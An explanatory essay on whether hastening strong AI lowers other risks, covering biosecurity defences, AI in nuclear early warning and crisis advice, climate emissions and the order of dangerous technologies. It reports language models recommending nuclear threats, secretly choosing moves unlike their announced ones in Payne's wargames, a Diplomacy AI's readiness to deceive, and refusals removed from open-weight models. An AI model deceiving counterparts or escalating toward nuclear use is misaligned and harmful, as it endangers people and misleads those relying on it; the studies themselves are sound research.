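Defenders have more of almost everything else, including money, computing power, data and trained staff. They can use the best models with relaxed safeguards, share their results and work in proper laboratories. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand these defences deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

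An attacker also has to succeed at several steps in a row, which is why Guerra recommends several layers of defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three separate barriers and each stops 80% of attempts, so 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, get through all three. If AI weakens each barrier so that it stops only 60%, 6.4% get through. Layers can make a successful attack very unlikely, but in this example moderate help at every step makes success eight times more likely. Improvements to the barriers also multiply, which helps the defenders.

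This reasoning applies best to individuals and small groups. A government with a secret weapons programme has its own money and laboratories, and may not need to buy DNA from a company that screens orders. Ticong reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warned, after the Science study appeared, that attention to software flaws could distract people from this larger threat. Masks, clean air and early detection would still help against a state's weapon, since they don't depend on stopping the attacker.

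So defenders probably have the stronger position in the long run, if they use it. The dangerous period begins when AI gives attackers substantial help and lasts until factories, stockpiles and screening rules are ready.

### What a race changes

AI can help attackers as soon as they get access to it, but physical defences take years to build. A race that brings AI sooner could lengthen the time between the two. The new American screening policy, for example, won't take full effect until October 2027. By then, if the AI Futures Project is right, AI may already be better at AI research than the best humans.

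Competition also leaves less time to find mistakes. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Before the release, SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused a set of hazardous requests when one layer of protection was switched off. OpenAI fixed this, and the updated version refused them all. The versions with full protection had refused them throughout, so the public might have been safe anyway. Still, the weakness was in a backup safeguard, and a company in a greater hurry could easily have skipped the outside testing that found it.

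Openly released models are harder to correct. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run it and train away its refusals, and the developer can't take it back. Open weights help scientists in poorer institutions. They also help a company that is behind win users quickly, so a race makes releasing them more tempting. Defenders can use the delay between the best closed models and equally capable open ones to prepare, but that delay shrinks when developers catch up faster.

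Specialised biology models often have even fewer protections. Epoch AI, a research group, found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of 1,196 biological AI models, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026). Many of these models may be harmless, and some may have undocumented protections. But about one in five is adapted from an earlier model and can inherit any dangerous abilities along with the lack of safeguards. Guerra would restrict access to only the riskiest biological data, though this could slow some useful research.

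Rival AI companies can still agree on some defences. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking for compulsory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This was easier than agreeing to slow down, because screening costs the AI companies almost nothing. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, even though their companies would have to pay for the screening. They already compete with firms that skip the checks, so a law that applied to everyone would remove a disadvantage. Both houses of Congress had bills to require screening by November 2026, but neither had become law.

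## Can AI reduce the risk of nuclear war?

AI might make nuclear war less likely by helping leaders avoid mistakes and by helping states check that rivals keep agreements. There is less evidence for this than there is for biology. Armed forces publish little about their warning systems, and in many of the public tests, language models act out invented crises. A race to build strong AI could give nuclear states new reasons to fear each other.

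### False alarms

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. AI could help prevent such false alarms by learning to recognise these reflections and comparing satellite data with radar and other sources.

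Even a very good warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. In a million days we would expect 10 attacks and about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise this share to only 50%.

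| Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

In the last row, the system is no better than in the first, but the countries are in a crisis and an attack is a hundred times more likely. Leaders now have good reason to believe an alarm, so a false one is much more likely to start a war.

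Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. If a radar also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and its errors are independent of the satellite's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both is then real 99.9% of the time. But if the same AI interprets both sensors, it could make the same mistake twice, and much of this benefit would disappear.

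Developers can test an early-warning AI on recordings of ordinary rocket launches, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. James Fearon raises this problem in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Military forecasts usually concern events for which there is no real test data, so it will be hard to tell whether an AI's probabilities are accurate or badly misleading. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, predicts that AI will improve strategic warning but also add new weaknesses that could lead to accidental escalation.

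### Advice in a crisis

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine launches it from nearby. An AI that could summarise the intelligence in seconds would leave leaders more of that time to think. They may lose this extra time if the other side uses AI to attack faster. A country gains far more time from weapons that can survive an attack, because its leaders can then wait to see whether the missiles are real.

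The advice leaders get would also have to be good. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. About half concerned escalation, and the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

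Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers to the escalation questions recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of these recommended threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Three of the models recommended nuclear threats or use more often when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option.

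The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. A leader who asked once would not learn that the same model might recommend something else if asked again. This inconsistency would make the advice hard to rely on, though the benchmark can't show whether the advice was wise because it has no correct answers.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

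In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises against each other. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The players led two invented superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces.

In every turn, both players went through three stages:

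1. They assessed the situation, including their own weaknesses and their opponent's credibility.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what to do, which could be different.

The 30 possible moves ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack. The opponent saw the move but didn't know it was an accident. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

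In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, understates the result by giving 95% as the share of scenarios with threats of nuclear strikes.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
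|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The simulations reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, and a simulated accident escalated this to all-out war. Threats rarely worked, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

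GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. When it faced a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of its games. A model like this might have passed a safety test without time pressure, yet become far more dangerous under a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

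These results are weaker evidence about real nuclear policy than the headline figure suggests. No people played the same game, so we can't tell whether they would have been more careful. The rules rewarded taking territory, and every game ended with a winner. Some instructions encouraged risk-taking, for example by telling one side that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. All three models are also much less capable than the best ones available now.

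The studies' rates of nuclear use also differ partly because one counts games and the other counts answers. Payne found nuclear use in 95% of games, while Jensen and colleagues' highest rate was 1.9% of answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the models, the instructions and the way each side reacted to the other.

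AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* places Payne's study among scores of similar projects. In 2024, research teams had already found that earlier models tended to escalate in simpler wargames, and that in one US–China scenario they were more aggressive than human experts. This tendency is a good reason not to let a chatbot run a crisis, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot would sway a human leader.

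### Who decides to launch?

An AI race could push states to hand more decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. If a rival's forces can act in seconds, a government may fear that its own will be too slow with people in charge. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to allow retaliation even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. They think something similar might appeal to a weaker state that is falling behind.

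Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. The Trump administration renewed the American commitment in May 2026, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows. The American, British and French wording covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that leads to it. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Russia says human judgment plays a decisive role, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international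 law doesn't define them. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026 the major ones were not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

They have also resisted outside pressure to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command and communications systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although all four had promised some form of human control. Israel and North Korea also voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. This doesn't mean they plan to automate launches. They have long disliked other countries telling them how to run their arsenals, and the resolution covered much more than the launch decision.

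Even if every country honored a pledge to keep humans in the loop, an AI could still effectively make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A president with ten minutes to decide may not have time to check an AI's assessment that an attack is almost certainly under way. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies safer uses in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and also suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight. In that role, an AI might look for reasons to doubt an alarm instead of recommending a response.

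### Checking treaties and negotiating them

AI can already help people search satellite images for weapons. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. People using it finished the search in 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours by eye, and were about as accurate. A hidden arsenal would be harder to find, because the missile sites have a distinctive layout and nobody was trying to fool the software.

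Satellites also can't detect how many warheads are inside a missile or a storage bunker. Inspectors can check this only if a government lets them in. AI could help them decide where to look and spot inconsistencies in the data that states exchange, but it can't make a government grant access.

Evidence on negotiation comes from settings with much lower stakes. In 2022, Meta's Cicero system played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game that depends on making and breaking alliances, and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on groups of British people who disagreed about politics. They preferred its summaries of their common ground to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Diplomats answer to governments, so agreeing on a good summary would achieve little. Payne also notes that research on Diplomacy has found both impressive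 negotiating skill and a worrying readiness to deceive.

There is currently little for AI to verify, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

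On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement in 2022, and that the five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He blames a lack of serious proposals and preparation, and better software would do little to fix that.

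An AI that can count a country's mobile missile launchers to verify a treaty could also help an enemy find them in a war.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* describes three ways AI might take this ability away. It could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the systems that command them, or make missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Lawfare reports that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could use sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

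Fearon thinks all of this is unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, without being able to rehearse. To use invented numbers, if a country has 50 such targets and AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% each, it is about 61%, and a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities.

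This calculation treats the targets as independent, but a cyberattack on the command system could disable many of them at once. Fearon answers that states can cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, and that an attacker who disabled them would probably gain only a temporary advantage. Missile defence faces similar problems, because the defender has to stop nearly everything while the other side can add decoys, missiles that change course at random, or bombs delivered by other means. Fearon also mentions a suggestion that countries worried about AI finding their submarines at sea could move them to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

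If Fearon is right, the first country to build strong AI could not conquer its nuclear-armed rivals. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. A country that feared for its survival could answer a rival's AI-designed weapons by raising the risk of nuclear war.

Yet the countermeasures create new dangers. Fearon accepts that states might hide bombs in enemy territory or program missiles to need no contact after launch, and that a new arms race could follow. Such measures protect against a surprise attack but make accidents and unauthorised launches more likely. They also take time to put in place, and a faster AI race leaves states less time to do so.

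Rendall and colleagues worry that a state may be quicker to shoot in a crisis if it thinks its missiles are vulnerable, even if it is wrong. AI also makes relative strength harder to judge, because people can't count an AI's abilities the way they count missiles. Two countries might each go into a confrontation believing they would win.

### Preventive attack and the threat of sabotage

A state that expects a rival's AI to dominate it might attack before the AI is ready. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs matter more than how close the AI really is. For a war to start, leaders would have to want to use force and decide that it was worth the likely consequences. Chinese leaders may not want to use force if they are content to follow American companies.

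An attack may also be unlikely because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring.

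In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this danger into a source of stability. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state's rivals would sabotage any bid it made to dominate them through superintelligence. The rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each state would know that its bid was likely to fail, so none would make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the great powers were already roughly in this position. They wanted states to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

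Critics have found several weak points. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote that mutual sabotage "probably won't work", and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needs changes before it could deter anyone. An intelligence explosion might be harder to detect than a nuclear one, because from outside it might look like a busy data centre. It is also unclear where ordinary progress ends and a bid for dominance begins. And sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can follow an attack.

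Sabotage might also only delay a project. A delay could be enough if the leader is three months ahead, but it would matter much less if the lead is two years. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its data centres or hurry to finish before anyone could act. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* predicts that the race will cause such a rush even without sabotage.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the premises behind this kind of deterrence. One is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Chinese leaders may not believe this yet. If they did, they would have more reason both to race and to threaten sabotage.

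The proposal's best feature is that it gives each side a reason not to race ahead even if it doesn't trust the other. But it needs good intelligence about a rival's laboratories, and the false-alarm problem applies here too. If real bids for dominance are rare, most reports of one could be wrong, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres because of a mistaken report could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

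## Can AI reduce the risk from climate change?

AI can cut greenhouse gas emissions and help people prepare for a hotter climate, but today's tools can make only modest cuts. Strong AI might do much more, particularly if it made clean energy very cheap.

### Schmidt's bet

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. Schmidt expected the world to miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. Marcus's *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* adds that a think tank Schmidt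 funds held the event where Schmidt spoke.

The prediction about the goals looks right so far. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. But the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief. Warming could return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above that level.

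The case for betting on AI rests mostly on how little data centres emit compared with everything else. Burning fuel released about 35,000 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 in 2024, and data centres were responsible for about 180 Mt of it, or 0.5%, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*. If AI cut emissions from all other sources by 1%, it would save almost twice as much as data centres emit.

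### What AI can already do

Electricity grids have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, which is harder when the supply depends on the weather. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes an AI forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier methods, so the grid can use more of its wind power. In eight European countries, AI adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings as the electricity market changes. This gives grids 2 gigawatts of demand they can shift, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Better control of heating and cooling can also save around 10% of the energy a building uses.

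AI can speed up the search for new materials. An American laboratory used AI to predict the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than standard calculations. Screening that would have taken years took days, and one candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%. Researchers still have to show that a battery made from this material will last and that a factory can produce it cheaply.

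Fusion is further from practical use. A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atoms in an extremely hot gas, called plasma, that magnets hold in place. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory showed that AI could control 19 magnetic coils at once and hold the plasma in several shapes. This solved one difficult control problem, but a power station would also need to produce much more energy than it used and survive years of neutron bombardment.

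Methane leaks are a more immediate target, because methane traps far more heat than the same weight of CO2. A United Nations observatory uses an AI model to look for leaks in satellite images. In a test on nearly 700 sites new to the model, it found 78% of the methane plumes, with a false positive rate of 8%. But when the developers published their results, about 1,000 warnings had led to confirmed, permanent repairs at only six sites.

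AI can also reduce the harm from warming that has already happened. Google DeepMind's 2024 weather model, GenCast, beat Europe's leading system on 97% of the forecasting measures that GenCast's developers compared. Google also predicts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries, according to *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025). Five days is enough time to move people and livestock if there is somewhere to take them.

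The race for strong AI has contributed little to most of these systems. Specialised models for grids and materials typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models, and much of the software that energy companies buy still relies on older kinds of machine learning. Frontier models are the main reason data centres need so much more electricity.

### How large could the cuts be?

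The two most useful estimates look very different:

| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cut in 2035 | 1,400 Mt | 3,200–5,400 Mt |
| Gases | CO2 | All greenhouse gases, converted to CO2 |
| Where the cuts come from | Industry, transport and buildings | Electricity generation, meat and dairy, and cars |
| Technology | Existing AI applications | Also new proteins and batteries that AI helps to discover |

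The IEA's estimated potential reduction of 1,400 Mt is equivalent to around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025). The estimate assumes widespread adoption, and the IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure it. In its 2026 update, the agency estimated that existing AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers and businesses use.

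Stern and colleagues get 1,800 Mt of their total from electricity generation, where they assume AI raises the output of existing solar and wind farms by up to 20%. Another 500–600 Mt comes from cars, mostly because AI makes them easier to share. The remaining 900–3,000 Mt comes from people replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins. Without AI, they expect these products to have 8–14% of the market in 2035. With AI, the share rises to 18–33% in one scenario and 27–50% in a more ambitious one.

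The top of that range is hard to believe. AI would have to help make alternatives that tasted as good as meat and cost no more, and then half the market would have to switch within about ten years. But the two estimates conflict less than you would think from their totals, because electricity generation and food provide 84–89% of the savings in *Green and intelligent*, and the IEA's 1,400 Mt mostly excludes them.

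Both are estimates of what could happen, though people sometimes quote them as forecasts. For example, former US vice president Al Gore told the Associated Press that Stern had predicted a 6–9% cut in emissions by 2030. The paper's estimate is for 2035, and it depends on adoption rates that Stern and colleagues chose.

### The emissions from data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity, and that their emissions will be around 350 million tonnes in 2035. IEA staff writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, put 2035 emissions at 500 million tonnes if people adopt AI rapidly.

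These projections are uncertain because the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but newer uses such as making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

Companies also disclose little about their emissions, so Harvard researchers had to rely partly on modelling to estimate those of 403 of the largest American data centres. Their estimate was 25.7 Mt of CO2 in a year, two to three times as much as previous studies had found, according to Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*. Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, thinks the AI industry's emissions over its whole life cycle may already exceed those of international aviation.

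### Does AI save more than it emits?

The IEA estimates that if AI makes the economy grow faster, the world could use 0.9–2.6% more energy in 2035 than it otherwise would. If that extra energy produced as much CO2 per unit as energy did in 2024, it would add roughly 315–910 Mt of CO2.

The table shows the resulting change in emissions in 2035, in Mt. "Full" adoption means the IEA's widespread adoption case, and the other rows are based on the assumption that savings shrink in proportion to adoption.

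| Adoption of AI tools | Savings | Data centres | Faster growth | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −1,400 | +350 | 0 | −1,050 |
| Full | −1,400 | +350 | +315 | −735 |
| Half | −700 | +350 | +315 | −35 |
| A quarter | −350 | +350 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | −1,400 | +500 | +910 | +10 |

Today's AI would probably reduce emissions if people widely adopted its useful applications, but with much less adoption, the world could be no better off. Even in the table's best case, the reduction is only 3% of 2024's emissions.

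The sum overstates AI's emissions in two ways. It attributes all emissions from data centres to AI, although they also handle email, films and much else, and it assumes that energy gets no cleaner by 2035. It also understates them by leaving out the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. The IEA itself declines to publish a single net figure, because it has good evidence about data centres but has to extrapolate the savings from individual case studies.

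*Green and intelligent* gives estimates much more favourable to AI. Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit 400–1,600 Mt in 2035, which would leave a net saving of 1,600–5,000 Mt. However, they don't count faster growth or the ways people might respond to cheaper energy and transport.

### Rebound effects and oil

When something becomes cheaper or more convenient, people tend to use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. Better routes and smoother driving can make a vehicle 5–10% more efficient. But if a self-driving car uses 10% less fuel per kilometre and its owner travels 20% further because they can sleep on the way, it uses 8% more fuel than before (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The IEA warns that self-driving cars could draw people away from public transport.

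AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas. In 2019, ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's technology, which included machine learning, could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an American oil region. Burning 50,000 barrels a day for a year would release roughly 8 million tonnes of CO2, though the net increase in emissions would be smaller because some of this oil would replace oil from elsewhere. Even so, one such contract could cancel the savings from many efficient buildings. Stern and colleagues left these uses of AI out of their estimates.

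Strong AI could make all these figures obsolete. The IEA's estimate of faster growth assumes that AI makes the world economy only 1.3–3.8% larger in 2035. The agency also cites a scenario in which AGI raises growth to 18% a year, which would double the economy about every four years. If energy use grew half as fast, it would double about every eight years. The effect on the climate would depend almost entirely on where that energy came from.

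### Is technology really the problem?

Schmidt thinks the world will miss its climate goals because it isn't organised to meet them, and better inventions wouldn't obviously fix that. Solar panels, wind turbines, heat pumps and electric cars already exist, but permits, prices, a lack of capital and political opposition often slow their adoption.

Stern and colleagues' own model supports this argument. They expect AI to do very little to speed up the adoption of solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023.

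Similar obstacles slow the adoption of AI. Many regulated electricity companies earn a return on what they spend on equipment, so they have a reason to build a new power line even when software could do the job more cheaply. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier to adopting AI and digital tools was their staff's lack of digital skills.

The technology companies have run into the same physical limits. The largest ones together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centres, but developers still have to wait for grid connections and gas turbines. The companies have also agreed to buy power from a new generation of small nuclear reactors, but the first probably won't open until around 2030. Their experience suggests that money and clever engineers aren't enough to remove such delays.

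New technology still matters. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. These cuts probably include some of the hardest, such as those in steel, cement and long-distance flights, and faster research could help with all of them.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that far cheaper energy would change the politics. For example, a coal plant might cost $30 per megawatt-hour to run. If clean electricity costs $50, a government has to force the owner to close the plant or pay the difference. If clean electricity costs $20, the owner can make money by closing the plant, even if people still disagree about climate change. Altman's hope of "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy", which Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes, is most persuasive as a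 version of this argument.

Cheap energy could also power machines that remove CO2 from the air. Removing a tonne takes roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours, so removing a billion tonnes a year would take 2,000 terawatt-hours, about four times what data centres use now. This is far too expensive today, but might not be if energy cost a tenth as much.

Recent events give the reply some support, since they show that changes in energy prices can move governments, though not necessarily quickly. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted energy supplies so badly that many governments now see electrification as a matter of national security. The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. Yet the agency's main scenarios barely changed, and November's UN climate talks failed to adopt a global target for electrification.

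Cheap power also has to reach people. An AI could write the environmental assessment for a new power line in an afternoon, but local residents may still object to the pylons. Elsayed-Ali contrasts Altman's and Schmidt's optimism with the companies' record so far. Google's emissions had risen by 48% and Microsoft's by 29% over a few years, even as both advertised their use of AI for sustainability.

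### How much does climate change justify haste?

Most people who study existential risk treat climate change mainly as a catastrophic risk. Warming of 2.4°C could kill many people through heat, hunger and disease and drive many more from their homes, but large parts of the world would remain habitable. The damage also builds over decades, so people have time to adapt and cut emissions further. Scientists think human emissions are extremely unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse effect that boils away the oceans.

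Climate change poses some risk of human extinction. The climate may be more sensitive than expected, and Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected the worst scenarios. Climate change could also raise other risks, for example if failed harvests brought nuclear-armed neighbours closer to war. But these are indirect routes to extinction, and strong AI would reduce the risk only if it interrupted them at some point.

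Because warming builds up slowly, a short delay to strong AI would also add little to it. The UN's climate panel estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If strong AI ended all emissions from burning fuel on the day it arrived, which is far more than anyone expects, waiting five more years for it would add 175 billion tonnes at 2024's rate of emissions, or about 0.08°C. If AI cut emissions by only the 1,050 Mt a year in the best row of the table, the same delay would add about 0.002°C.

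A delay of 20 years would matter much more, since it could add about 0.3°C if AI would otherwise have ended those emissions. Delay could also matter if even a little extra warming caused the irreversible loss of an ice sheet or a rainforest. But spending a few years making strong AI safer would do the climate very little harm, even if Schmidt is right about what AI will eventually do.

By the same reasoning, data centres emitting 350 Mt a year for ten years would warm the planet by less than 0.002°C. But every industry could call its own share small. At November's talks, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said: "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". Companies would not need to wait for strong AI to keep the voluntary pledge made at the talks, which was to run data centres on clean power and publish more about their emissions.

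## Would strong AI sooner mean less existential risk in total?

Waiting a few more years for strong AI would do the climate little harm, but people who want superintelligence soon for the sake of safety usually worry about other dangers, including some from technologies that don't exist yet. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much safer each extra year of preparation makes AI, and how much danger from everything else humanity faces in that year. Both numbers are guesses, but comparing them shows how extreme they would have to be for hurrying to reduce the total risk.

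### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument for hurrying in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. Advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, is another risk, because people could use it for war or terrorism. A friendly superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

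Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 10% chance. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, similarly thought that a well-aligned AI would help considerably with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing to align AI. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he added that nanotechnology might even make matters worse, since the extremely powerful computers it made possible would let people build AI with less understanding of how it worked. Bostrom developed the case further in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected superintelligence to almost eliminate natural threats such as asteroids, and to reduce accidents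 with new technologies because it would be better than people at recognising when to take precautions.

This argument is about the order in which technologies should arrive, and it doesn't imply that anyone should hurry. In the example, suppose that waiting gives researchers time to cut the danger from superintelligence from 10% to 4%. Humanity then faces nanotechnology first, but the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, which is lower than if it had rushed. Yudkowsky preferred AI to come first "all else being equal", but rushing leaves less time for alignment research.

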